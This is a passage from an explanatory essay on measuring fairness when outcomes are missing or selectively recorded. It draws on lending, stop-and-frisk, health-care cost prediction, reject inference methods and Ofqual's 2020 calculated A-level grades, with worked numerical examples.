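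The direction of the error depends on how the old system selected people. Kallus and Zhou also took real records of credit card holders, treated them as the whole population, and removed the 10% with the lowest incomes. Adjusting a model on the remaining records put people under the median age of about 32 at a disadvantage over a range of cutoffs. When they instead removed the 10% with the lowest income per dependant, older people were at a disadvantage. Younger people have lower incomes but smaller households, so the two rules remove different people. An analyst who knows only that low earners are missing therefore cannot tell which group the adjustment will harm.

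Kallus and Zhou's largest experiment used New York City's stop, question and frisk programme, in which police officers stop and sometimes search people on reasonable suspicion. Officers made about 600,000 stops in 2011, and around nine in ten produced no evidence of a crime. Kallus and Zhou trained a model on stops for suspected weapon possession to predict who was carrying nothing. They then adjusted it so that, among the people stopped, it would wrongly flag 11% of the innocent people in each racial group. To estimate how it would perform across the city, they reweighted the stops to match each precinct's population by race.

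| Share of innocent people wrongly picked out | In the stop records | Across the city (estimated) |
|---|---|---|
| White | 11% | 11% |
| Black | 11% | 14% |
| Black Hispanic | 11% | 15% |
| Other | 11% | 16% |
| White Hispanic | 11% | 20% |

A stricter adjustment that equalised both kinds of error narrowed the range to between 15% for white people and 22% for white Hispanic people. The city-wide figures depend on Kallus and Zhou's assumption that, within a precinct and racial group, everything else on the officer's form would look the same for people whom the police never stopped. This is hard to accept in full, because the form lists reasons for suspicion, and officers presumably stop people who give them more of those. The exact percentages are therefore uncertain, but the adjustment's failure to carry over does not depend on them.

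### Judging loan models on approved applicants

Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova looked for the same effect in lending, using 7,414 personal loan applications from new customers to the Commonwealth Bank of Australia between July 2017 and July 2019. The median loan was 10,000 Australian dollars. The bank funded 44.9% of the applications, and 2.0% of the funded loans defaulted within five months. The groups were regions. The most disadvantaged quarter of Australian regions supplied 21.7% of the applications and 19.7% of the funded loans.

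Nobody knows which refused applicants would have defaulted, so Coston and colleagues simulated both funding decisions and defaults. They used a fifth of the applications to fit one model of which loans get funded and another of which loans default, and generated the simulated data from these two models. They therefore knew every applicant's simulated outcome but could hide it from the models they were testing. They evaluated each of those models twice, once on all applicants and once on funded applicants alone.

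On funded applicants alone, every model appeared to have a smaller disparity in average predicted risk between disadvantaged regions and the rest. Models built only on funded loans also appeared more accurate than they were. The loan example shows the same pattern in an extreme form. Accepted people in both groups have an average score of 0.9, while the group averages for all applicants are 0.66 and 0.48. When a lender screens out the riskiest applicants, both the remaining people and the groups are more alike.

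The experiment probably shows the direction of the error better than its size. Coston and colleagues fitted their model of default to funded loans and applied it to all applicants, so outcomes in their simulated data were missing at random. Real loan officers who act on unrecorded information could make the distortion larger or smaller. The data were also limited, since a fifth of 7,414 applications would contain only about 13 defaults.

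### When the recorded outcome is a stand-in

Even an outcome recorded for everyone can be the wrong one to predict. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, obtained rare access to a commercial program that health systems use to choose patients for extra care, such as help managing several chronic illnesses. By industry estimates, such tools are used on about 200 million people in the United States every year.

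The program's developers wanted to find the patients with the greatest health needs. *Machine Predictions and Human Decisions* (Autor 2025), a set of economics lectures at MIT, explains that choosing patients becomes a problem of pure prediction if the sickest patients benefit most from the extra care. But insurance records don't include health needs, so the program predicted each patient's medical costs for the next year instead. It did not use the patient's race.

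The program's score was calibrated for the wrong outcome, cost instead of health. Black and white patients with the same score went on to have about the same costs ($5,147 and $4,995 at the median score, $35,541 and $34,059 in the top 5%), so the program passed the tests available to its makers. But at the same score, Black patients were considerably sicker, with worse blood pressure, diabetes, kidney function and anaemia. Among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, care for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than care for white patients. Obermeyer and colleagues attribute this difference to obstacles to getting care, such as transport and time off work, to how doctors treat Black patients, and to how far those patients trust their doctors.

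The program automatically enrolled patients in the top 3% of scores. In that group, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic illnesses than white patients, according to the trade publication Healthcare Dive. Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a correction that replaced the healthiest white patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. In the simulation, the Black share of enrolled patients rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

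This differs from the bank's problem because the health system had a cost for every patient. But a cost appears only when somebody receives treatment, so an untreated illness adds nothing to the bill, much as a refused applicant adds nothing to the repayment records. In both cases an earlier decision or barrier determined what the data contain.

When a model predicts a stand-in for the outcome that matters, predicting it more accurately does not help and can do harm. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* challenges the common view that a model should use all the data available. Suppose a patient's distance from the nearest hospital lowers their spending but has no effect on their health. A model that uses distance will predict costs more accurately, but it will rank remote patients lower for help they need as much as anyone.

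A model could instead predict something closer to need, such as the number of active chronic conditions. That number also comes from medical records, and doctors can diagnose only the patients they see. If Black patients see doctors less often than equally sick white patients, the count would also miss some of their illnesses.

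## Filling the gaps with predictions

A bank can estimate whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. It trains a model on its borrowers' repayment records and uses it to predict an outcome for each refused applicant. It then calculates each group's rates over all applicants, using true outcomes for accepted people and predicted outcomes for refused people. Statisticians call this imputation. It avoids the 100% true positive rates that come from looking at borrowers alone, but the resulting rates depend on predictions that the bank cannot check.

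In the loan example, three in ten refused applicants in each group would have repaid. If the model gives each of them a 0.3 probability of repaying, the 400 refused people in group H count as 120 repayers and the 700 in group L as 210. The bank adds these to the 540 repayers it already knows about in group H and the 270 in group L, and gets the correct true positive rates, 540/660 and 270/480.

But the bank's records contain nobody who scored 0.3. A model trained on those records might predict the borrowers' 90% repayment rate for everybody, or extend a trend in the data too far and predict rates that are too low. The table shows what the bank would calculate from different predictions.

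| Predicted share of refused people who would repay, H / L | Predicted repayers among the refused, H / L | Apparent base rate, H / L | Apparent true positive rate, H / L | Apparent gap in true positive rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% / 30% (correct) | 120 / 210 | 66% / 48% | 81.8% / 56.3% | 25.6 points |
| 30% / 15% | 120 / 105 | 66% / 37.5% | 81.8% / 72.0% | 9.8 points |
| 15% / 15% | 60 / 105 | 60% / 37.5% | 90.0% / 72.0% | 18.0 points |
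| 56% / 15% | 225 / 105 | 76.5% / 37.5% | 70.6% / 72.0% | −1.4 points |
| 90% / 90% | 360 / 630 | 90% / 90% | 60.0% / 30.0% | 30.0 points |
| 0% / 0% | 0 / 0 | 54% / 27% | 100% / 100% | 0 points |

When the model predicts that 56% of the refused in group H and 15% in group L would repay, it predicts 330 repayers in total, exactly the true number. Yet the gap nearly disappears and now slightly favours group L. Someone who knew only the true total would conclude that the model was accurate.

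### How prediction errors distort the gap

Valdrighi and colleagues give an exact formula for the distortion. Let r be a group's refusal rate and ε the model's average error among the group's refused members, here meaning the prediction minus the true outcome, so that ε is negative when the model is too pessimistic. For base rates,

measured gap = true gap + (r_H ε_H − r_L ε_L).

The data contain true outcomes for accepted people and predictions for refused people. If a share r of a group is refused and the predictions for them are off by ε on average, the group's estimated base rate is off by r × ε. Suppose 70% of group L is refused, and the model predicts a rate of 15% for them instead of the true 30%. The error is −0.15, so the group's estimated base rate is 0.7 × 0.15, or 10.5 points, too low. The gap in base rates then appears to be 28.5 points when it is really 18.

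The same errors affect the true positive rate differently. The number of qualified people the bank accepted is a matter of record, so only the total number of qualified people can be wrong. The measured rate is the true rate multiplied by

κ = true base rate / measured base rate = 1 − rε / measured base rate.

For group L, κ is 0.48/0.375 = 1.28, which raises 56.3% to 72%. The fewer repayers the model predicts among the people refused, the larger the share of qualified applicants the bank seems to have accepted. Such pessimistic predictions also make refusals look more accurate. With the 15% prediction, the share of correct decisions in group L appears to be 86.5% instead of 76%, so the bank seems to judge group L more accurately than group H, where the share is 82%.

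The estimated gap in true positive rates can be wrong even when the model makes the same average error for both groups. If the model predicts that 15% of refused people in each group would repay, the estimated gap still shrinks from 25.6 points to 18, because the bank refuses 70% of group L and only 40% of group H. Group L therefore has more predicted outcomes, so the same average error distorts its true positive rate more.

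Valdrighi and colleagues warn that software trained to reduce the measured gap may do so through these errors, without changing the true gap. They derive conditions that rule this out. To guarantee that the true gap in base rates is at most 5 points, it is enough to keep both the measured gap and the error term, r_H ε_H − r_L ε_L, within 2.5 points of zero. The conditions for true positive rates have the same form, with tighter limits if the model overestimates the number of qualified people in either group. But all the conditions depend on ε, the error among refused people, which a lender cannot observe.

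### Yes/no labels

So far each refused person has counted as a fraction of a repayer, but many procedures need a definite outcome for everyone. Rounding the probabilities, so that 0.3 becomes a default, can distort the group rates. In the loan example, it turns every refused applicant into a defaulter, and both groups' true positive rates come out at 100% even though the probabilities were exactly right. Valdrighi and colleagues instead draw each label at random, so that a person with a probability of 0.3 counts as a repayer three times in ten. Any one person's label may be wrong, but the group totals are right on average if the probabilities are.

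Medical data often contain yes/no labels assigned by default. Chang and Wiens (2024), in *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels*, studied records that count patients as healthy if they never had a diagnostic test. If doctors test one group less often, more of its sick members are recorded as healthy. Chang and Wiens call this disparate censorship, and a model trained on such data can amplify it.

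One remedy uses expectation-maximization, a general method for incomplete data, with one model of who gets tested and another of who is ill. The algorithm repeatedly estimates the missing outcomes with its current models, then refits those models to the completed data. On synthetic data and in a sepsis detection task, the method reduced the difference between the groups' ROC curves, which plot true positive rates against false positive rates at every cutoff, without lowering overall accuracy (AUC). The improvement comes from modelling how doctors decide whom to test, since repeating the steps adds no new test results, so it depends on that model being roughly right.

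### Reject inference in credit scoring

Credit scorers have imputed the outcomes of refused applicants for decades, mainly to build better scoring models rather than to measure fairness. *Can reject inference ever work?* (1993) reviewed several classes of method. The most direct is extrapolation, which applies a model built on accepted applicants to the refused ones. MathWorks' *Use Reject Inference Techniques with Credit Scorecards* demonstrates two ways of recording the result. A hard cutoff labels each refused applicant good or bad, while fuzzy augmentation enters each one partly as good and partly as bad.

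*An Overview on the Landscape of R Packages for Credit Scoring* (2020) describes two other methods, augmentation and parcelling, which both start by sorting all applicants into bands by score. In augmentation, the analyst finds the share of each band that the lender accepted, then refits the model on accepted applicants, giving more weight to those from bands with lower acceptance rates. If the lender accepted 25 of the 100 applicants in a band, each of the 25 counts four times. Parcelling allows for the possibility that the lender used information missing from the score to pick the better risks within a band. The analyst assigns refused applicants a higher default rate than borrowers in the same band, perhaps 20% if 10% of the borrowers defaulted. The analyst chooses how much higher, as the French study *Réintégration des refusés en Credit Scoring* (2019) notes. This is a problem for a fairness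 audit because the assumed default rate largely determines a group's true positive rate.

These methods have done little to improve credit models. The French study found that augmentation and parcelling performed about as well as a model built on accepted clients alone, sometimes slightly better and sometimes slightly worse. *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019) reports little evidence of improvement from the older methods and proposes a version of self-learning, in which a model labels some refused applicants and then trains on its own labels. In *Fighting Sampling Bias*, Kozodoi, Lessmann and Alamgir (2024) developed a more cautious form that labels only selected refused applications, but still concluded that reject inference has "modest potential" and that lenders have more to gain from correcting how they evaluate their models.

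A change that has little effect on a scorecard can have a large effect on a fairness measure. The French study judged models by the Gini coefficient, which depends only on the order in which a model ranks people. Halving every refused applicant's predicted probability of repayment would not change how those applicants rank against each other, but it would raise group L's true positive rate from 56% to 72%.

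Missing outcomes can also far outnumber observed ones. *Hidden Tails* (2026) uses records from LendingClub, an American online lender. For 2012, they contain 53,367 loans with known outcomes, of which 8,644 defaulted, and 337,277 refused applications. An audit that imputed the missing outcomes would be guessing 86% of the total. If 20% of the refused applicants would have repaid, the lender accepted 40% of its qualified applicants; if 40% would have, it accepted only 25%. The loan and refusal files also record some data differently. For a refused applicant, the loan amount is the sum requested, but for a borrower, the lender's credit department may have reduced it. A model trained on one file may therefore make errors on the other.

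A model's agreement with a lender's past refusals does not show whether the refused applicants would have repaid. *AI-BAAM* (2025) describes a scorecard built on approved loans to small Malaysian businesses and then applied to 264 refused applicants. The scorecard rated 256 of them high risk, eight medium and none low. The paper takes this as a sign that the refusals rested on genuine indicators of risk. That may be right, but no one observed whether any of the 264 would have repaid. If the lender counted the 256 as defaulters in a fairness audit, it would appear to have turned away at most eight creditworthy firms.

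### Reweighting accepted applicants

Augmentation is a simple case of a more general method, which gives more weight to accepted people who resemble the refused and uses their outcomes to estimate what the refused would have done. Suppose 100 applicants in group L have the same file and the bank accepted 20, of whom 8 repaid. Each of the 20 stands for four of the 80 refused, so the analyst infers that 32 of the 80 would have repaid. This estimate is correct on average if the outcomes are missing at random.

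The estimate gets worse as acceptances become rarer. If the bank had accepted only one of the 100, that person would represent the other 99, and the analyst would infer that either all 99 would have repaid or none would. If the bank had accepted nobody with this file, as happened with the applicants who scored 0.3, the analyst would have no one to reweight.

Valdrighi and colleagues estimate the missing quantity in their formula, the model's error among refused people, by reweighting its error among accepted people. They give the most weight to accepted people who resemble the refused, then add a safety margin that grows when the two groups differ more and shrinks as the lender accepts more people. A lender can then satisfy the conditions by making better predictions, or by refusing fewer people in a group whose outcomes it predicts badly.

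The published bound limits only how far the true error can lie above the estimate. It therefore protects against overestimating how many refused people would repay, but not against underestimating that number, as with the 15% predicted for group L. Adding a margin on both sides of the estimate would fix this.

Valdrighi and colleagues built the conditions into a learning algorithm and tested it in three simulations based on real data, covering loans, bail and places on a preparatory course for Brazil's national school exam. In the lending simulation, a borrower's credit score rises one step after a repayment and falls one step after a default. Every lender starts with funds of 1,000 and aims to keep the gap in true positive rates within 5 points.

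| Lender's method | True gap in true positive rates | Final funds |
|---|---|---|
| Maximise profit only | 38 points | 1,625 |
| Three fairness algorithms that make no allowance for missing outcomes | 30 to 41 points | 1,627 to 1,630 |
| Fairness algorithm given everyone's true outcome | 5 points | 1,157 |
| Valdrighi and colleagues' algorithm | 3 points | 1,246 |

The three fairness algorithms in the second row did little better than the lender that ignored fairness, since the gap among accepted people is always zero. The new algorithm nearly eliminated the true gap without seeing the refused applicants' outcomes, but it earned 246, compared with 625 for the profit-maximising lender. It still earned more than the algorithm that knew every outcome, because it accepted more people to improve its predictions.

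The other results were weaker. In the school simulation, no method brought the gap in base rates within 5 points; the new algorithm reached 12 points and the profit-maximising one 15. In the lending simulation, when fairness was measured by the share of correct decisions, the gap was 7 points for the new algorithm and 4 for the profit-maximising lender. In one version of the bail simulation, two algorithms achieved a gap of zero by refusing bail to everyone. In all three simulations, outcomes depended only on recorded data, so they were missing at random by design.

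The tests also show that unreliable weights harm the disadvantaged group most. The algorithm penalizes reliance on very large weights. When Valdrighi and colleagues removed this penalty, the largest weight rose above 150 in the disadvantaged group, compared with about 10 in the other. The lender had accepted fewer people from the disadvantaged group, so a few borrowers had to represent many refused applicants.

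### Combining predictions with weights

Combining imputation with reweighting can correct an error in either one. Suppose a model predicts that 25% of the earlier 100 applicants with the same file will repay. That means 20 repayers among the 80 refused and 5 among the 20 accepted, but 8 of those accepted repaid, 3 more than predicted. Since each accepted person stands for four refused people, the analyst adds 3 × 4 = 12 to the 20 predicted repayers among the refused and gets 32, the same answer as before. If the model had predicted the correct 40%, the average correction would have been zero, even with the wrong weights. Statisticians call such estimates doubly robust because they need either the predictions or the weights to be right, but not both.

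Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, extended this approach to a model used in a new place, where the people differ from those in the training data and nobody has recorded outcomes yet. They tested it on records of intensive-care patients in American hospitals, in which a laboratory result exists only if a clinician ordered the test. In simulations using these records, older people were at higher risk and less likely to have a recorded outcome. In the three hospitals whose patients differed from the original hospital's, the combined estimate of the model's error was the least biased. Methods that corrected for only one of the two problems were often misleading.

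Ulichney and Coston then violated their assumptions one at a time. When they removed outcomes from one tail of the population, the combined estimate was still accurate on average. The bank's problem is more severe, because it has no outcomes for more than half its applicants. When an unrecorded factor influenced both whose outcomes were observed and what those outcomes were, every method became more biased as the factor's influence grew.

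### When the decision used unrecorded information

When a loan officer interviews applicants and writes nothing down, what the officer learned is a factor missing from the file, and neither predictions nor weights based on the file can reveal it.

The standard remedy is a shadow variable, a variable recorded for everybody that helps predict the outcome but has no influence on the decision after accounting for the outcome and the rest of the file. Suppose the files included applicants' rent payments but the officer never looked at them. An analyst could try different assumptions about how strongly the officer's choices tracked repayment, and reweight the borrowers under each. Under the right assumption, the reweighted borrowers would have the same mix of rent records as all the applicants.

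Bücker (2026), in *The price of a weak shadow variable*, re-examined a published credit-scoring study and a second, much larger application, and found no usable shadow variable in either. This is to be expected because a lender that wants to predict repayment will use any characteristic that helps, so whatever predicts the outcome also affects the decision. The rent records qualify as a shadow variable only if the bank overlooked them.

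A valid shadow variable may not help much either. Bücker shows that as the variable's relationship to the outcome weakens, the range of answers compatible with the data widens without limit. Collecting more records of the same kind narrows that range only slowly.

### Adding a few true outcomes

Some of these difficulties disappear if an analyst can find out the true outcomes of a small random sample. Prediction-powered inference combines such a sample with predictions for everybody else. Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*, give the simplest version, for estimating an average:

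estimate = average prediction for people without known outcomes + average of (outcome − prediction) for people with known outcomes.

Suppose the model predicts that 15% of the 700 refused people in group L would repay, and the bank somehow learns the true outcomes of 100 of them chosen at random. About 30 would repay where the model predicted 15, so the correction is about 15 points and the estimate rises to about 30%, the true figure. Now suppose the bank instead calculates the correction from its 300 borrowers in group L. The model predicts that 90% of them repay, and 90% do, so the correction is zero. The estimate for the refused people stays at 15%, and the estimate of group L's true positive rate stays at 72%.

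The method therefore requires that the people with known outcomes be a random sample of everyone the estimate covers. Song and colleagues add that the analyst must have trained the model on other people's data and that the file must be complete for everyone. A model usually fits the people it learned from better than it fits anyone else, so reusing them makes its errors look too small. In their tests on housing data, this mistake, known as double-dipping, produced confidence intervals that were too narrow. When prices were missing for reasons related to the prices themselves, every method gave biased estimates, including the ordinary one that uses only the known prices.

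Poor predictions leave the estimate unbiased but do not make it more precise. In the loan example, the prediction is 15% for every refused person in group L, so the estimate is only as precise as one from the sample of 100 alone. By chance, the share of repayers in such a sample would usually fall between 21% and 39%, which gives estimates of the group's true positive rate from 50% to 65%. Predictions narrow this range when they are higher for likely repayers than for likely defaulters.

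Zou, Witten and Williamson (2026), in *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation*, adapted the method to true and false positive rates. They calculate the rate from the known outcomes, then adjust it using the difference between the rate based on everyone's predicted outcomes and the rate based on predicted outcomes for only the people in the known sample. They use the data to set the size of the adjustment, so in large samples the result is at least as precise as using the known outcomes alone. They also provide versions for when the recorded data of people in the known sample differ from everyone else's.

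In *Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference*, Gao and Gronsbell (2025) fit a separate imputation model for each group and include the decision as a predictor. Within each group, the prediction errors then average about zero both among the people accepted and among those refused. This brings ε in Valdrighi and colleagues' formula close to zero for both groups, so the measured gap is close to the true one.

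Gao and Gronsbell applied the method to a model that identifies depression from hospital discharge summaries. Experts had labelled 872 patients, and another 28,766 had no label. Adding the unlabelled patients cut the variance of the estimated gaps between white and non-white patients by at least 43.5%, about as much as labelling three-quarters more patients would have. The audit found no statistically significant difference between the groups.

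In their simulations, an older imputation method underestimated the gap in true positive rates when its assumption about how scores and outcomes are related was false. With 400 labelled people, its 95% confidence intervals contained the true gap only about 70% of the time. With 1,000, they contained it less than 40% of the time, because the additional data narrowed the intervals around the wrong value.

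A hospital can often obtain a random sample of outcomes by paying clinicians to read more charts, because a patient's depression exists even if nobody has recorded it. A refused loan applicant has no repayment outcome to record, so the bank would have to make the loan to observe one.

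## Predicted grades in place of exams in England in 2020

The bank in the loan example lacks outcomes only for the people it refuses, but in England in the summer of 2020 a whole year group had no exam results. On 18 March the government cancelled that summer's exams because of the coronavirus pandemic, including A-levels, which most university applicants in England take at about 18. Universities usually make offers that depend on A-level grades, which run from A* down to E, with U for ungraded. Ofqual, the exams regulator, had the exam boards issue calculated grades, which were predictions of what pupils would have got. The calculated grades covered 718,276 A-level entries by 274,567 pupils.

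### How the calculation worked

Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020) sets out the method. For every pupil in every subject, teachers sent in the grade the pupil would most likely have got and the pupil's rank among everyone taking that subject at the school. Ofqual wanted the ranking because teachers are better at judging which pupils are stronger than at estimating their grades. In earlier research, about half of teachers' estimated grades were exactly right, a third were too high and a sixth too low.

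In larger classes the calculation used the ranking and ignored the teachers' grades. The number of each grade to hand out came from the school's own record. For each grade k, the predicted share of the class with that grade or better was

P_k = c_k + r(q_k − p_k).

Here c_k is the share of the school's pupils who got grade k or better in the subject over the previous three years. The term in brackets adjusts for a class that is stronger or weaker than earlier ones, using results in GCSEs, the exams that pupils take at about 16. In it, q_k is the share of this year's pupils who would get grade k or better if they did as well as pupils nationally with similar GCSE results, and p_k is the same figure for the school's earlier pupils. The weight r is the share of pupils with usable GCSE records, either this year or in the earlier years, whichever is lower. If r is zero, the school's past results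 carry over unchanged.

In Ofqual's worked example, 38 of a school's 89 earlier pupils (42.7%) got a B or better. Based on GCSE results, the expected share was 43.7% for the 2020 class and 38.3% for the earlier pupils, and r was 0.89. The predicted share for the 2020 class was 42.7 + 0.89 × (43.7 − 38.3) = 47.5%. The class had 35 pupils, so the top 17 in the ranking got at least a B. The pupil ranked last got a U, whatever grade the teacher had proposed.

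Finally, the exam boards placed all pupils in a subject on one scale of marks, according to their grade and rank. They then moved the grade boundaries so that national results matched a national prediction.

Ofqual treated small classes differently because a few past results are a poor guide to how the next few pupils will do. It measured class size by the harmonic mean of the 2020 entry and the total entry over the earlier years, an average that lies closer to the smaller number. If this figure was below 5, pupils got their teachers' grades, and if it was above 15, the statistical prediction determined their grades. Between 5 and 15, the calculation combined the two. For example, a school with 8 pupils in 2020 and 24 over the previous three years had a harmonic mean of 12, so the teachers' grades had a weight of 30% and the prediction 70%.

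### A strong pupil at a school with weak results

Suppose 20 pupils at an invented school take A-level biology. Over the previous three years, 60 pupils took it and none got an A*.

| | A* | A | B | C | D | E | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier pupils | 0 | 3 | 9 | 18 | 18 | 9 | 3 |
| This year, if GCSE results are like earlier years' | 0 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| This year, if the top pupil has outstanding GCSEs | 0 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 3 | 1 |

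If a school's top-ranked pupil would have got an A* in the exam, but the school's past results allow only one A and no A*, she gets an A. Her grade regresses toward the mean of the school's past results.

The GCSE adjustment may not be enough to get her an A*. In Ofqual's specimen figures, 36.1% of pupils in the top tenth for GCSE results get an A*, compared with 0.5% of those in the fifth tenth. If she is in the top tenth and the pupil she replaces would have been in the fifth, the predicted share of A* grades rises by 1.8 percentage points ((36.1 − 0.5)/20). In a class of 20 that is about a third of a pupil, which rounds to none. The predicted share with an A or better rises from 5% to 8.6%, or 1.7 pupils, which rounds to two. Her GCSEs therefore raise the second-ranked pupil from a B to an A, while she stays on an A. She would get an A* only if the final national step lowered that boundary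 far enough.

Ofqual described any errors in the calculated grades as unbiased. That can be true across the country even if the errors tend to lower the grades of able pupils at schools with weak records. Suppose 100 schools have the same weak record and ordinary GCSE results, and each has one top-ranked pupil. In exams, 15 of these pupils would have got an A*, 70 an A and 15 a B, but all 100 are given an A. Fifteen grades are too low and 15 are too high, so the average error is zero, yet every pupil who would have got an A* gets a lower grade. An equally good pupil at a school where a quarter of earlier pupils got an A* would almost certainly have been given one.

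The same problem affected whole classes at schools whose teaching had improved. GCSE results measure pupils' attainment before a course starts, so adjusting for them could not account for better teaching during the course. If a whole class would have done a grade better than earlier pupils with similar GCSEs, all of their calculated grades were likely to be too low.

### The test on 2019 results

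Ofqual had no exam results for 2020, so it tested its method on 2019. It predicted that year's grades using data from the previous three years and compared them with the grades pupils actually got. The method predicted 68% of A-level grades exactly in history, 65% in biology, 61% in maths, 52% in drama and 50% in French. Most of the other predictions were off by one grade. In schools with at least ten pupils in a subject, more than 90% of predictions were within one grade of the actual grade in 51 of 55 subjects.

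These figures probably overstate the method's accuracy. The test had no teachers' rankings for 2019, so it ranked pupils by their actual exam marks. Even with this perfect ranking, about four in ten maths grades were wrong. In 2020, teachers' ranking mistakes added to these errors. But the test left out the special treatment of small classes, which may have made the method look less accurate than it was in some subjects.

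Ofqual also pointed out that ordinary exam marking is imperfect. The chance that a marked paper gets the grade a senior examiner would give it is in a similar range to the accuracy of the calculated grades. The comparison is fair for the number of errors, but a marking error does not normally depend on how pupils at the same school did in earlier years.

In A-level biology, the predictions were less accurate at schools with weaker past results. Because the estimates were unbiased, Ofqual did not regard this as a disadvantage to those schools. That reasoning holds for a school's overall results, but a pupil who loses a grade is not helped when a classmate gains one.

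The first part of Ofqual's equality analysis has the same limitation. Using the 2019 test, it compared each school's predicted results with its actual ones and checked whether the difference depended on the mix of pupils. It covered three A-level subjects and five at GCSE, and most effects were tiny. The largest was in GCSE history, where the model overpredicted the share of grades at 4 or above by 1.6 percentage points for a school with 10 percentage points more white pupils on free school meals. A comparison of whole schools cannot show what happened to the strongest pupils within them. Because the 2019 data contained every pupil's real grade, it was possible to check directly how often the model predicted a lower grade for pupils who got an A* at schools with weak records.

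### Results by school and background

When the grades came out on 13 August 2020, 39.1% of A-level grades were lower than the teachers' grades, about 281,000 in all. Most fell by one grade, but about 25,000 fell by two or more. Another 58.7% were unchanged and 2.2% went up.

National results still rose. The share of grades at A or above was 27.6%, 2.4 percentage points more than in 2019, mainly because students in small classes kept their teachers' grades, which were generous. In Latin, 72% of schools had classes small enough to use the teachers' grades alone, and the share of grades at A or above was 19.7 points higher than the statistical prediction. In psychology, only 8% of schools had classes that small, and the difference was half a point.

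The share of grades at A or above varied by type of school.

| School type | 2018 | 2019 | 2020, calculated | Change from 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 45.8% | 43.9% | 48.6% | +4.7 |
| Selective state | 37.5% | 36.0% | 37.2% | +1.2 |
| Academy | 24.9% | 23.6% | 25.3% | +1.7 |
| Comprehensive | 21.3% | 19.8% | 21.8% | +2.0 |
| Sixth-form and further education colleges | 21.6% | 20.5% | 20.8% | +0.3 |
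| Other | 23.6% | 24.4% | 28.0% | +3.6 |

Ofqual compared these differences with those of a normal year, and they were larger. The changes ranged from −1.9 to +0.8 points between 2018 and 2019, and from +0.3 to +4.7 points in 2020. Class size is the most likely explanation for the gap between independent schools and colleges. Independent schools often have small classes and teach subjects that few pupils take, while colleges tend to have large groups, whose grades were set statistically.

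Ofqual had foreseen part of this and decided not to lower everyone else's grades to offset the generous ones in small classes. Pupils in large classes therefore did not get lower grades as a result, but they were competing for university places with pupils who had kept their teachers' grades.

The gaps by family background changed much less. The second part of the equality analysis compared 2020 with the two previous years in 30 subjects, again using the share of grades at A or above.

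| Pupils | 2018 | 2019 | 2020, calculated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible for free school meals | 18.6% | 18.1% | 18.0% |
| Not eligible | 25.3% | 24.2% | 25.1% |
| Poorest third of neighbourhoods | 21.0% | 20.0% | 21.0% |
| Most affluent third | 28.7% | 27.6% | 28.3% |
| Black | 17.3% | 16.4% | 17.7% |
| White | 25.7% | 24.7% | 25.5% |

The gap for free school meals grew from 6.1 points in 2019 to 7.1 in 2020, but it had been 6.8 in 2018. The gaps by neighbourhood and between Black and white pupils narrowed slightly. Ofqual concluded there was no evidence of bias. These figures are good evidence that the calculation did not widen existing gaps much, but weak evidence that equally able pupils got equal grades. A method that carries forward each school's record will tend to reproduce earlier gaps whether or not it grades individuals correctly.

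The figures closest to the strong pupil in the example are for pupils in the top third for GCSE results. Among them, the share of grades at A or above rose from 44.8% to 48.6% in the poorest neighbourhoods and from 52.1% to 55.8% in the most affluent. As a group, high achievers from poor areas did not fall further behind. But many of them attend schools with good results, so the figures do not isolate those at schools with weak records.

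### The case for adjusting grades and the case against

Ofqual first pointed to the teachers' grades, which would have put 37.7% of A-level grades at A or above, compared with 25.2% in 2019, and raised the share of A* grades from 7.7% to 13.9%. Ofqual interviewed more than 50 school staff, and almost all the teachers said they had predicted how pupils would perform on a good day. That is reasonable for one pupil, but some pupils have a bad day every year, so grades predicted this way tend to be too high overall.

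The stronger argument for adjusting teachers' grades was that some schools were more generous than others. Some gave teachers the school's past results as a starting point, or revised grades that strayed too far from them, and others did not. Without adjustment, a pupil at a cautious school would have lost out to an equally good pupil at a generous one. Ofqual also examined ways to give teachers' judgements more influence at some grades, but tests with real GCSE data suggested that this could penalise pupils at schools whose grades were closest to the statistical prediction, and not those at the most generous schools. In its *Letter to heads of centre summer 2020 results* (2020), Ofqual argued that adjustment would let universities and employers trust the grades as much as any other year's.

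Critics objected to judging pupils by their schools. In an email sent before the results, one warned that "inequality will be baked into the system", asked what the government would do for pupils from ethnic minorities and those on free school meals, and objected that the method would harm improving schools. Schools Week (2021) published the email after a freedom of information request. Schools had little chance to examine the method in advance because Ofqual held back its precise details until results day.

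The two cases are partly about different things. The teachers' grades are good evidence that some national adjustment was necessary for 2020 grades to mean the same as 2019 grades, but not that a school's past results should limit what its best pupil could get. The equality analysis is fairly good evidence against the critics' fear of wider gaps between social groups, but it does not resolve their complaint about individual merit. As in the dispute over fairness measures, each side could point to a comparison that supported it.

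### The withdrawal and what followed

On 17 August, four days after results day, Ofqual stopped basing awards on the calculated grades alone. Pupils instead received the higher of their teacher's grade and the calculated grade (Ofqual, *Summer 2020 results analysis*, 2020). This raised the share of A-level grades at A or above to at least 37.7%, with more than 70,000 more such grades than on results day.

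Universities had already used the calculated grades to decide which applicants had met their offers. Many pupils they had rejected now qualified, and far more applicants had the required grades than universities had planned for. The government lifted its cap on student numbers so that universities could admit more of them, but a pupil whose first choice was full might still have to go elsewhere or wait a year.

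Later research found no large shift in results between social groups. Lee, Stringer and Zanini (2020), in *Student-level equalities analyses for GCSE and A level*, compared the teachers' grades, the calculated grades and the final grades with results from 2018 and 2019. Ofqual reported the conclusion in *Summer 2020 outcomes did not systemically disadvantage students* (2020). According to Education Business' *Poorer pupils not disadvantaged by exam outcomes* (2020), the calculated grades would have matched the earlier relationship between pupils' backgrounds and results more closely than the final grades did, but the differences were small. The closer match is unsurprising because the calculation used earlier results, and it does not show which grades were closer to what each pupil would have achieved.

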